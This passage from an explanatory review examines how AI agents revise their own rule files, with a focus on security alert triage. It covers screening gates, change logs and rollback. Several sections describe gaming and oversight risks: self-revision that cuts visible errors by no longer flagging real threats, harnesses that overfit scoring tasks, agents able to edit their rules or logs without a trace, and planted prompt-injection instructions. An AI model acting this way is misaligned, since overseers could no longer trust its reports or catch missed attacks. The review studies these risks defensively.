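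Yang and colleagues' reviewers did far worse, recovering only four or five of the 69 concerns about stale content. They were doing a general review of a proposed change, with most of the version history removed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's auditors were told to look for stale statements and could read the history. The gap suggests that routine review of new edits is a poor substitute for a separate search for old errors.

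### Rules that outlive their failures

A rule can also become unnecessary because the model no longer makes the mistake that prompted it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, running each three times with its fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't return even without the fix. In the fourth, which involved a stale count, the agent left wrong totals in the documentation in all three runs without an automated check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed with the check.

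This is weak evidence that the other fixes are obsolete. By the formula used for the triage trial, three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. Only one of the three cases tested the removal of a written rule. In another, the written ban on a punctuation mark stayed in place and only the automated check was missing. In the third, the agent never attempted the dangerous command the fix was meant to block. The original failures also happened on different models, so the replays can't show that an upgrade fixed them.

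Some rules may never have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, badly overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs with a rule about estimates, the same number as without the rule.

### Do long rule files hurt performance?

The growth of rule files matters more if surplus rules do harm, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chakrabarti cites earlier research in which models followed instructions less well as the number of instructions rose. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) found no significant effect of file length across 1,650 coding sessions. Compliance with a test rule was 60.0% in a 25-line file, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500.

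McMillan tested one simple rule, which told the agent to start every function with a fixed comment, and varied the amount of other text around it, whereas models in the research Chakrabarti cites had to satisfy many requirements at once. An agent could follow one simple rule as well in a long file as in a short one and still fail more often to follow all the rules together. McMillan's comparison of lengths also had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, though a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more functions within a session, a pattern McMillan noticed only during the analysis.

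Other experiments compare agents with and without an instruction file. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's review describes one in which agents worked faster with the file, and another in which the file brought no consistent gain in task success and raised costs by over 20%. Neither isolates the effect of file length. Chakrabarti's real cases come closer. Cutting files by three quarters lowered compliance, but the rewrites also changed which rules remained.

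None of these experiments measured missed threats, so they don't show how long a triage agent's skill should be. A SOC still has a reason to keep it short, because somebody has to review it.

### From code to playbooks

The closest coding equivalent to a SOC playbook is a workflow that starts an agent automatically after a repository event such as a failed test. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,248 of these workflow files. Among files with at least 120 days of history, 78.2% were still being edited in the fourth month. Only 9.4% of a hand-labelled sample explicitly addressed prompt injection, the use of hostile text to redirect an agent.

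One of their examples is a complete revision loop in the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime. One agent investigates test failures, another tries to fix them, and a third studies the results and proposes edits to the other two agents' instructions. After maintainers rejected a change to a cryptography test, the third agent proposed sending such cases to the engineers responsible for that area. The new rule took effect only after human review.

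Coding repositories can show how rules accumulate when edits are easy, reasons are missing and reviewers are busy, and a SOC that lets an agent edit its skill would face the same conditions. Repositories are less useful for estimating how quickly a SOC would notice a bad rule, because a stale coding rule often breaks a test, while a triage rule that wrongly closes an alert usually produces no such signal. In *Codified Context* (2026), an outdated specification led a coding agent to calculate damage in a game from old data fields, and testing exposed the error in the same session.

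Stale facts are also harder to spot in a SOC. A developer who moves a folder can correct the instruction file in the same commit because both are in one repository, but an engineer who moves payroll servers into the backup subnet may never have seen the triage agent's skill. Nobody in these studies was trying to exploit a stale rule, but an intruder could look for one.

Rule-file growth may be more dangerous in alert triage than in coding, because each surplus rule that closes alerts hides more of them from analysts, while a surplus coding rule mostly adds a needless restriction. The coding figures are therefore better treated as evidence of how rule files change than as estimates of how much harm SOC rules cause.

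### Keeping rules current

The best-supported practice is to record why each rule exists. For the backup rule, the reason would name the server, the account and the nightly job, so a reviewer could see that the rule covers far more than the original problem. Once the job ends, the rule is no longer justified. Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion will sometimes remove rules that are still needed, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding safety-relevant rules from automated deletion.

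Expiry dates would deal with rules that nobody remembers to question. None of these studies tested expiry dates, though Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends giving each rule a retest date and recording which model version prompted it. In triage, a rule that closes alerts can expire by default, since losing it gives analysts some extra false alarms. But a rule that escalates alerts should stay in force until someone has tested its removal, because the agent may start missing attacks without it.

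Retesting makes the most sense after a model upgrade, when old rules may no longer help and their wording may affect the new model differently. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. A SOC could replay the backup server's alerts with the rule removed. If the new model recognises the backup job without it, the owner can delete the rule and close the gap it leaves for intruders. Rules that help the agent catch attacks need far more than three replays, including some of rare attacks.

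For facts that software can look up, mechanical checks are more dependable than audits by a language model. A program could compare the backup subnet with the company's inventory every night and suspend the rule whenever a new kind of machine appears. Comparing the skill only with its approved text would miss that change. But each check covers only what its author thought of. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, a different form of stale documentation appeared within one to nine days of each new check. One program there that blocked dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and it missed a dangerous command written slightly differently.

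## Tests of a gate that screens rule changes

An audit finds a stale rule only after the agent has been using it, sometimes for months. An admission gate, such as REFINE's requirement of perfect recall, tests each edit before the agent uses it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested a more general gate by running the same revision loop with and without it and counting the harmful changes that took effect.

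The setting is compliance screening at a lender, which works much like alert triage. Each case concerns a person who owns part of a company through a chain of other companies, and whose name matched an official watchlist, a list of political figures or a negative news report. The agent flags the case for an analyst or clears it. When a supervisor reinterprets the law, the old rules flag too many cases, so the agent has to revise the rules.

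### The two conditions

The gate tests each proposed change on past cases with known correct answers and compares the results with those of the current rules. To pass, a change must reduce the error that prompted it by more than chance would explain and preserve nearly all the answers that were already correct.

The improvement test covers only the n stored cases where the targeted error is possible. If the agent has been missing cases it should flag, these are all the cases that deserve a flag. Let b be the number of them that the change repairs and c the number that it newly gets wrong. The estimated gain g and its variance v are

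g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

The change passes if g − 1.96√v > 0. The left-hand side is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the gain.

The breakage limit covers errors of every kind. Let C be the set of stored cases that the current rules get right. The change passes only if

(cases in C that the change gets wrong) / (cases in C) ≤ 0.005

Suppose the store holds 400 cases that deserve a flag. A proposed change catches 30 that the agent used to miss, but misses 10 that it used to catch. The estimated gain is 20/400, or 5 percentage points. The variance is about 0.000244, so the lower bound is 0.05 − 1.96 × 0.0156, or about 1.9 points, and the change passes the improvement test. But the current rules got 1,800 stored cases right, and the change breaks 10 of them, or 0.56%, so the gate rejects it even though it would catch 20 more cases overall. With nine breakages,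 the change would have passed.

The breakage limit counts a new false alarm and a new miss equally. That did little harm in Akhtyamov's data, where between 24% and 54% of cases deserved a flag. A change that stopped the agent from flagging would have broken far more than 0.5% of its correct answers. Attacks are much rarer among a SOC's alerts. If only 40 of the 1,800 correct answers were caught attacks, a change meant to reduce false alarms could miss nine of those attacks, more than a fifth, and still pass. A SOC that borrowed this gate would need a separate limit on missed threats, like the one in REFINE.

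### The credit-screening simulation

Each run of the simulation had 23,000 cases. After 70% of them, the correct rule changed in one of three ways. The supervisor raised the ownership stake that requires a flag, dropped some kinds of name match, or changed how to calculate ownership. Someone who owned half of a holding company that owned 40% of the customer counted as holding 40% under the old calculation but 20% under the new one, which is below the 25% threshold.

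The agent could revise its rules over the next 3,450 cases, and Akhtyamov measured its errors on the final 3,450. One loop proposed small edits, such as a new threshold. If it failed three times in a row to fix the same kind of error, another loop proposed replacing the whole check with one from a small library. The gate screened every proposal. Akhtyamov ran the test ten times for each combination of three kinds of change and three levels of severity, for a total of 90 runs.

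The agent and the proposer were simple programs, not language models. The agent applied the rules, and the simulation reversed its answer at random in 2% of cases. The proposer picked edits at random from a short list, and the library always contained the right replacement. The simulation therefore tests whether the gate can separate good edits from bad ones within a small, tidy set, but not whether it can do so with the free text that a language model would write.

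The gate admitted 144 of the 7,449 changes the loops proposed, and none of the 144 increased errors on held-out past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases. This check admitted 550 changes from the same loops, and 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

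The table shows the false-alarm rate followed by the missed-flag rate, in per cent, for changes of medium severity.

| What changed in the correct rule | Agent's rules left alone | Revised without the gate | Revised with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ownership threshold | 28.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Fewer kinds of name match | 36.9 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 79.7 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| New ownership calculation | 27.4 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 32.7 | 2.0 / 1.9 |

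An operator who tracked only false alarms could not have told the last two columns apart. When fewer kinds of match counted, the agent without the gate missed about four in five of the cases it should have flagged. It also made more errors during the revision period than it would have made with its outdated rules.

In one run, the proposer suggested ignoring all official watchlist matches. On the stored cases, this change removed 287 false alarms and added four, so it easily passed the improvement test. But the agent would then clear watchlisted people with large stakes, which broke 864 of the 6,696 previously correct answers (12.9%), so the gate rejected the change. After more rejections, the library loop proposed the new ownership calculation, which the gate admitted. It cut the false-alarm rate by 26.3 percentage points and broke 0.31% of correct answers.

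The audit found that the gate admitted no harmful edits, but Akhtyamov calls the audit weak by construction. Akhtyamov split the stored history into alternating cases, using one half for the gate and the other for the audit. The same rule labelled both halves, so an edit that passes on one will almost always pass on the other. The error rates on later cases are better evidence, and with the gate, the missed-flag rate stayed at about 2% at every severity.

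Experiments suggest that a gate would need to reject many of the changes that language models propose. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise a coding agent's harness and let it test draft edits before submitting them. A draft fixed a failing task it was meant to fix in only 17 of 170 trials. Across 18 runs, the edits the model submitted fixed 148 tasks in a separate validation set and broke 134.

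### Why visible errors mislead

Analysts in the simulation review every flagged case, so they see every false alarm. They recheck only 5% of cleared cases, so each miss has a one-in-20 chance of coming to light. The chance that they see none of m misses is 0.95ᵐ. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one,

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.1, so m ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 ≈ 45

A SOC that missed one attack a week would need about ten months to reach 45 misses. If it rechecked 20% of closed alerts, 11 would be enough.

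Counting visible errors therefore gives one false alarm the same weight as 20 misses. An edit that removed 30 false alarms and caused 400 misses would look like an improvement, because analysts would see 30 fewer false alarms and, on average, only 20 of the misses. The easiest way for an agent to reduce its visible errors is to stop flagging cases. A drop in visible errors indicated a real improvement only when the ownership threshold rose, because the correct repair was then to flag fewer cases.

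Akhtyamov's gate avoids this bias by testing on stored cases where every answer is known, including the cleared ones. A SOC doesn't start with such a store, because nobody has checked most of its closed alerts. It would have to build one, either from a period when analysts reviewed every alert or by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts and adding staged attacks.

Revision without such a test can also fail when a language model writes the edits. The framework in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) accepts any new version that runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, added a feature that shortened the agent's history to help with long tasks. On a set of banking tasks, the feature deleted the customer's requests, and the agent's first run scored lower than the original version.

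### When the gate blocks correct changes

A gate's decisions are only as reliable as its stored answers. When Akhtyamov kept the answers from before the reinterpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. It rejected those 470 because each correct repair counted as a new error under the old answers.

The remedy was to write the new interpretation as a short program and run it over the facts of each stored case. A person has to write that program, and if it is wrong, the gate will favour changes that reproduce the mistake. In the simulation, the program was also the correct set of rules, so an operator could have put it in force directly. The approach is more useful when the facts in stored cases are tidy but the live agent has to extract facts from documents.

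Most SOCs couldn't relabel their history this way, because they use analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. Once a company blocks a known attack at the edge of its network, someone has to change the old verdicts on that attack, or the gate will reject a skill that correctly closes the alerts. REFINE avoids this problem by drawing fresh cases for each round.

The gate also rejected correct changes because of noise. When the ownership calculation changed at the highest severity, it blocked the right replacement in half of the runs, and the average false-alarm rate stayed at 18.1%. The old rules gave many wrong answers, and the simulation's random errors reversed 2% of them, making them right by luck. In those cases, the same errors made the new rules' correct answers wrong, and the gate counted these as breakages. Because the replacement changed so many answers, these accidental breakages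 alone could exceed the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% fixed all ten runs without letting in a harmful change, though Akhtyamov tried this only for changes to the ownership calculation.

Language models would probably make this worse, because they can give different answers to the same case on different runs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, half of all changes in validation results did not recur when the researchers reran the task. Their system therefore counts a task as fixed only after it passes twice. A SOC could run the old and new skills several times on each stored alert, and set the breakage limit according to how often the old skill's own answers vary between runs.

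A cautious gate can also stop a good agent from improving further. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove conditions under which a gate admits only real improvements. If Z is the share of tasks the agent fails, and δ is the average change the gate tolerates on tasks the agent already handles, the gain from failed tasks has to exceed (1 − Z)δ, the largest loss that could be hidden among the successes. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, with δ at 2%, the gain has to be more than 1.6 percentage points. For an agent that fails only 1%, it has to be more than 1.98 points, but fixing every failure would add only one. The gate can then admit nothing until the operator lowers δ, and a lower δ takes more test cases to enforce.

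### Overfitting to a gate

Repeated use also weakens a gate. An edit that repairs and breaks cases equally often has no real benefit, but it has about a 2.5% chance of passing Akhtyamov's improvement test by luck. If an agent proposes 100 such edits and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. The breakage limit would stop some of these edits. The simulated loops proposed about 83 changes per run, but they drew on a short list of edits and had little room to exploit chance. A language model that is told why its last edit failed can tailor the next one to the test.

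Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of an agent's apparent improvement comes from overfitting to the tasks used to score it. Language models revised harnesses to raise their scores on a set of tasks. An analysis agent, with a person checking its work, then looked for shortcuts that suited only those tasks and switched off any it found. The researchers used the resulting drop in score to estimate overfitting. In the 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain, and extra computing time explained another 14%.

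One of these harnesses, for simulated household tasks, grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and reached a perfect score without calling the language model. It had fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning things, and a table of where each object usually was. In five of the 21 settings, the revised harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues also found that validation scores were not enough to prevent overfitting.

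A separate check can catch the crudest cases. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), another agent inspects every edit and rejects those that copy failed cases and their answers into the rules. The triage agent's backup rule would probably pass that check, because it copies no individual alert and looks like a general policy.

Hiding the test cases from the proposer also helps. Wang and colleagues showed theirs only validation scores and task numbers, with none of the task content. They acknowledge that this still leaks information and can inflate their validation scores, and they measured final performance on a third set of tasks. *VACE* (2026) contains a similar warning about using one validation set for repeated decisions. According to Cai and colleagues, the system in *Self-Harness* (2026) admits an edit only if it improves results on a development set or a held-out set and worsens neither. The held-out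 set, like GEPA's second set of cases, is then no longer an independent measure because it helps decide which edits are admitted.

Cai and colleagues' guarantee requires fresh reference data after every adopted change, and the chances of error at each step must add up to no more than the operator's overall limit. To keep the total chance of a harmful adoption below 5% over 100 revisions, each test could have only a 0.05% chance of error. By the formula used for the triage trial, a new skill would then have to catch 757 attacks in a row, instead of 299, to show that it misses fewer than 1%. Few SOCs could supply that many new attacks for each adopted change, so a SOC that wants a strict gate will have to admit rule changes much less often than an agent can write them.

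### Harms that the gate does not measure

The backup rule would pass Akhtyamov's gate. If the stored cases include two weeks of false alarms from the backup server, the rule repairs all 14 of them and breaks no other case, because no intruder has yet stolen credentials on those machines. Four repairs with no breakages are enough to pass the improvement test, however large the store is. The gate would reject the rule only if somebody had staged enough credential thefts in the backup subnet and added them to the store.

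Akhtyamov's cases contain no information about sex, ethnicity or other protected characteristics, so the gate could miss that a change treated one group unfairly and admit it. The design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, though the EU's AI Act calls for such monitoring in credit scoring.

A tester can also overlook harms by choosing the wrong cases. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the proposer tried its drafts only on tasks that the current harness failed, so it could not learn whether an edit broke something that already worked. The final harness did worse than one from a system with no such trials. Proposers that could revise their own procedures learned to include tasks the harness already passed in 34 of 81 trials, compared with 2 of 89 for proposers that couldn't.

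Small losses can also build up across edits. Akhtyamov's gate compares each proposal with the rules currently in force, so each admitted change can break up to another 0.5% of correct answers. Twenty changes could break nearly 10% of the answers that were correct at the start. *HarnessX* (2026) had a similar problem, although its gate rejects any edit that loses even one task the agent had already solved. Five similar edits passed in a row and the sixth caused a 14% drop in performance, yet no edit had broken the gate's rule. A SOC could guard against slow losses by also comparing each proposal with the last baseline that a person approved.

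### An investing system with a protected core

Some rules may be too important for an agent to change, even through a gate. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built, Steward, which cannot revise its own risk limits. Its nine language-model agents trade US stocks, and some can receive new instructions based on past results. Steward traded with $100,000 of simulated money at live prices for 102 trading days between April and September 2026, and no person took part in its trading decisions.

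Ordinary code turns the agents' intentions into orders. It blocks any position above 20% of the portfolio, any sector above 40%, and all purchases after a 3% loss in one day. The revision loop can't change this code or the instructions of the two agents that enforce discipline. Each proposal must name a target from a fixed list of the six agents whose instructions may change, and software rejects any other name. A bad lesson could still lead Steward to buy the wrong stocks, but it couldn't raise the limit on the size of each position.

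Steward also uses code to calculate how its decisions turned out. One agent had judged 134 of 163 sales correct. But the shares that agents chose to sell had made about $800 in profit when sold, and they gained another $19,900 afterward. A SOC has nothing like a share price to show that an agent closed the wrong alert.

Each quarter, a language model reviews the record and proposes up to three short lessons. The gate mainly checks their form. A lesson must be brief, cite a number from the record, differ from existing lessons, and avoid words such as "never" and "override". The gate does not test whether a lesson improves decisions, which Feng and colleagues measured separately by rerunning recorded inputs with and without each lesson.

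The first lesson for the trading agent was to buy less of a stock after strongly negative news. The gate withheld it because it was 282 characters long, over the limit of 200. The researchers tested it anyway and found no detectable effect. Eight of the ten relevant purchases stayed within one percentage point of their original size, and the other changes were no larger than those from rerunning the old instructions.

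The second lesson passed every check, and the gate put it into force on September 30. It was an instruction for another agent to recommend either acting or waiting, and to say what stood in the way, when that agent had recorded the same missed opportunity on three or more evenings. In the reruns, the agent used this format in 5 of 20 relevant reports, up from none. But it named 25 of 64 recurring missed stocks, compared with 26 before. The lesson relied on a count of earlier misses that the agent's input didn't include.

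Feng and colleagues use the term "undetected inertness" for edits that pass every check but change no decision. The September lesson was nearly inert, since it changed the format of some reports but did not help the agent find more of the missed stocks. Such edits lengthen the rules and can lead an operator to believe wrongly that a problem is solved. Akhtyamov's improvement test would have caught the September lesson. The reruns, which cost about $16, would also have caught it if Steward had required them before adoption.

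The trading results provide little evidence about self-revision because neither lesson was in force during the 102 days. The gate withheld the first lesson and did not adopt the second until three weeks after the trading study ended. The protected core remained intact throughout. In reruns with hostile instructions planted in the news, the trading agent followed none of them in 30 attempts.

A triage agent could have a similar core, such as code that always escalates alerts about the company's most sensitive servers. But a core protects only what its designers listed, so if they had left out the backup subnet, the agent could still have closed the alerts there.

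### When agents write the tests

In A-Evolve, the framework that lets a system edit its own tests, Lin, Lu and colleagues divide each revision into four steps. The system diagnoses what went wrong, plans an edit, writes it and verifies it. Suppose an agent calculates response times from a company's logs, and an update renames a field in them. The system traces the failures to the old name, writes code to handle the new format, adds tests for it and keeps the change only if all the tests pass.

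A-Evolve raised the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 32% to 64% on 50 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. When Lin, Lu and colleagues removed its steps one at a time, performance fell most without verification. Without that step, defective tools, including some with syntax errors, entered the stored rules.

That supports testing before adoption, but a syntax error is an easy fault to catch. An agent that misunderstands a problem can write a bad rule and a test based on the same misunderstanding. A triage agent might add a test that feeds in last week's backup alerts and checks that the new rule closes them. The test would pass without checking how the rule handles an intruder. Akhtyamov's gate is safer in this respect, because people set its formula and limits and write the program that supplies its answers.

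*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which language models write small programs that inspect another agent's planned actions and block dangerous ones. A separate auditor, also a language model, checks each program for logical errors and ten common types of security flaw, such as storing passwords as plain text. It repairs faulty programs in up to three rounds and discards any that still fail.

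The audit found many flaws, even though the instructions for writing the programs had warned against all ten types. On average, more than 20% of the new programs that DeepSeek or GPT-4o wrote were vulnerable. After the audit, the share of programs with flaws fell from 44.8% to 8.2% for DeepSeek on programming tasks and from 15.9% to 1.9% for GPT-4o on finance tasks.

These figures come from the auditor, which also made the repairs, so Yang, Liu and colleagues asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing its verdicts. The researchers found flaws in 86 of 360 programs before repair and 26 of 360 afterwards. The auditor had labelled six of those 26 safe. The repairs removed most of the flaws, but a second language model is not reliable enough to be the only check.

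The audit is also narrower than Akhtyamov's gate. It checks a program's code for faults but doesn't rerun the program on stored cases to see which earlier decisions would change. One of EVOLVE's programs searches an agent's planned action for phrases such as "bypass security" and "hide confidential". That program could have none of the ten flaws and still miss an attacker who used different words.

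## Designs for recording and reversing rule changes

Even a strict gate will admit some bad rules, because it tests only for harms that appear in its test cases. When analysts find a bad rule, they need to know what changed, when it changed, and what the agent did as a result. Then they have to reverse the damage, which can take far more work than deleting the rule.

### What a change record contains

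Akhtyamov expects every rule change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way back. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), which summarises earlier work on compliance, adds the agent's identity and the time. It also stresses that software should create the record when the event happens, not reconstruct it afterwards. A full record for the invented backup rule might look like this:

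| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version before | Skill version 41 |
| Version after | Version 42, which adds "close credential-theft alerts from the backup subnet" |
| Triggering cases | 14 alerts from one server, February 17 to March 2; analysts dismissed all 14 |
| Stated reason | The nightly backup job sets off one false alarm a night |
| Test result | Closes all 14 alerts and breaks no earlier correct answer; the test cases include no credential thefts in this subnet |
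| Proposer | Triage agent |
| Approver | None |
| Time in force | March 3, 06:00, to March 12, 06:00 |
| Model and tools | Hosted model, January version; log-search tool 4.2; detection rule, revision 31 |

A reviewer could spot the problem from this record alone. It shows a rule that covers a whole subnet but is based on one server, with no approver and no test against credential theft there. The stated reason also gives a figure the reviewer can check later, one alert a night. If the rule closes many more than that, the backup job can't be the whole explanation.

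The last field matters because the same rule can have a different effect with another model or tool. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies in the baseline for a release. The definitions a rule depends on can also change, such as which machines belong to the backup subnet. *MemShift* (2026) names three agent memory formats that record where an item came from but not which version of a definition it depended on.

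Akhtyamov's gate also logs the proposals it rejects. These entries are worth keeping because a long run of similar rejected proposals may mean an agent is tailoring its edits to the test.

### Hash-chained logs

Investigators can rely on a record only if nobody has altered it. Many designs protect the log with hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whatever the text's length. Changing one letter of the text gives a very different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

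In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions, computes

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ)

Here n is the entry's number, rₙ is its content, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. Suppose someone changes the approver in entry 42, the backup rule, from "none" to a manager's name. A checking program starts at the first entry and recomputes every hash. At entry 42, its result differs from the stored hash. If the forger has also replaced that hash, the program finds the mismatch at entry 43, whose stored hash was computed from the old one. Deleting entry 42 or swapping it with its neighbour also breaks the chain. Akhtyamov ran such a check on 540 logs with 43,814 entries, and all passed.

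A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 42 onwards. Deleting entries from the end also goes unnoticed, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, proposes storing the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else, ideally with a second organisation. An altered log will then not match the outside copy.

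Computing the hashes takes little computation. The software in *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core, far more than any log of rule changes would need. The alerts that trigger rule changes may contain employees' names, but privacy is still manageable. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of the sensitive content, so an operator can erase the content later and still verify the chain.

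### Why the log must be out of the agent's reach

A valid hash chain does not show that a log is complete or accurate. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because an omitted event has no hash to check and a false entry gets a valid hash.

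The agent should therefore have no write access to the log. One arrangement is to let only a separate deployment program write to the log or the skill, because an agent that could edit its skill directly could change its rules without leaving an entry. The agent sends this program a proposal, and the program runs the test, obtains approval, adds the log entry, and only then installs the new version. Akhtyamov's gate likewise writes its entry before a change can take effect. To detect drift, a program only has to compare the hash of the skill in force with the hash in the latest log entry.

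Even a log kept outside the agent doesn't show that the agent's stated reason for a rule change is true. If the agent had falsely written "machines in this subnet only run backups", the log would still protect that statement from being altered. Reviewers still have to check the cases that triggered the change.

An investigator may also be unable to reproduce what the agent did from the log alone. Akhtyamov notes that an agent with identical rules can behave differently on a hosted model if the provider changes the model, the settings drift, or a tool returns different data. To reproduce a decision, the SOC would need the same model version and settings, and stored copies of the tools' responses. Akhtyamov also recommends running a fixed set of prompts periodically. Different answers can be a sign that the model has changed even though nobody edited the rules.

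### What a rollback has to reverse

Suppose that on the day the backup rule took effect, the company also installed a monitoring tool on other machines in the subnet. The tool's logins set off the same detection rule 39 times a day. The nightly backup job adds one more alert, and the agent closes all 40 each day. Analysts find the backup rule after nine days and decide to roll it back. Rolling it back could mean restoring the old text, undoing the actions the agent took under the new text, or removing later rules that the agent learned from the results.

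Restoring the text takes seconds if the old version still exists. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of an agent's whole memory after every write, so an operator can return to any earlier state. But going back deletes the later versions, which an investigator might need. Kumiho, a system described in the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), instead keeps every version and moves a tag to the active one. Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), notes that a rollback must also restore search indexes and presets built from the text. Otherwise the agent might still find a deleted lesson through an old index.

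Telling an agent to ignore a lesson is less effective than removing it. Su and colleagues gave agents long conversations, then had them return to an earlier point and answer questions as if the rest had never happened. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the answers scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct ones when ChronoMem restored an earlier memory, and 19.3% when the model had the full history and an instruction to disregard the later part. Stronger models may follow such an instruction better.

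ChronoMem also lets users describe the version they want in ordinary language, but in these conversations it selected the right one only 20.5% of the time. Operators should therefore choose a version by its number, which is in the change record.

After restoring version 41, the SOC still has to reopen the 360 alerts closed over nine days, at 40 a day. Reviewing them would take 60 hours at ten minutes each. The SOC can find them quickly only if the software recorded the skill version and applied rule for each decision. Analysts could begin with the 351 that didn't come from the nightly backup job.

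*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which an operator can always cut back, from the agent's effects on the outside world, which are only partly reversible.

For reversible actions, designers use a database technique called compensation, in which a second action cancels the effect of the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to a saved checkpoint and running compensating actions for the actions the agent has already taken. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use compensation. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, has an undo agent that keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if a repair makes things worse.

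Restoring an agent's state without compensating for its actions can cause new harm. If an agent is restored to a checkpoint from before it paid a bill, it won't remember paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. Similarly, a triage agent could quarantine a laptop that an analyst had just released.

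The agent may also have learned from the bad rule's results. Suppose that after five days, it treated its own 200 closures as evidence that the monitoring tool is harmless and wrote a second, company-wide rule, "close credential-theft alerts caused by the monitoring tool". If analysts delete only the backup rule, the second rule stays in force. They could remove both by restoring all of version 41, but they would also lose every useful lesson the agent has stored since.

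*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to remove only the stored items that depend on an invalid one. It links each item to its sources. When an item is found to be invalid, the system withdraws everything derived from it, tries to rebuild those items from sources that are still valid, and restores only the ones that pass a check. In the paper's tests, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in service. MEMOREPAIR's withdrawal step left none, but this is guaranteed only if the links are complete. When the researchers removed 1% of the links, 17.7% of affected items stayed in service, because one missing link can hide every item further along the chain.

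Most agents would probably struggle to meet that condition. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that designers build skill libraries to accumulate and reuse skills, not to reverse them after harm. In the example, the second rule's record would have to list the 200 closures as its triggering cases, and each closure would have to name the backup rule. A simpler precaution is to let the agent learn only from analysts' verdicts, not from its own closures.

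### Knight Capital's failed rollback

An old version can be more dangerous than the one that replaced it. On August 1, 2012, a partial rollback worsened an incident in which Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost over $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

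Knight's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to trading venues still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had activated it.

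Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, starting on July 27. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The staged installation gave little warning because the trading programme that needed the new code didn't begin until August 1. That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

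While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

The old code had been harmless for years because no orders carried the flag. By August 1 orders did carry it, so the earlier version was no longer safe. Withdrawing a faulty update often helps, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage, but only if the older version still suits current conditions. For example, version 41 of the triage skill might trust a server name that the company has since reassigned to a different machine. The SOC should test an old version on current alerts before restoring it.

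In the meantime, the SOC can stop the agent from closing alerts and send them all to analysts, as REFINE does when no skill passes its gate. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails about a Power Peg error, but staff generally did not read such messages.

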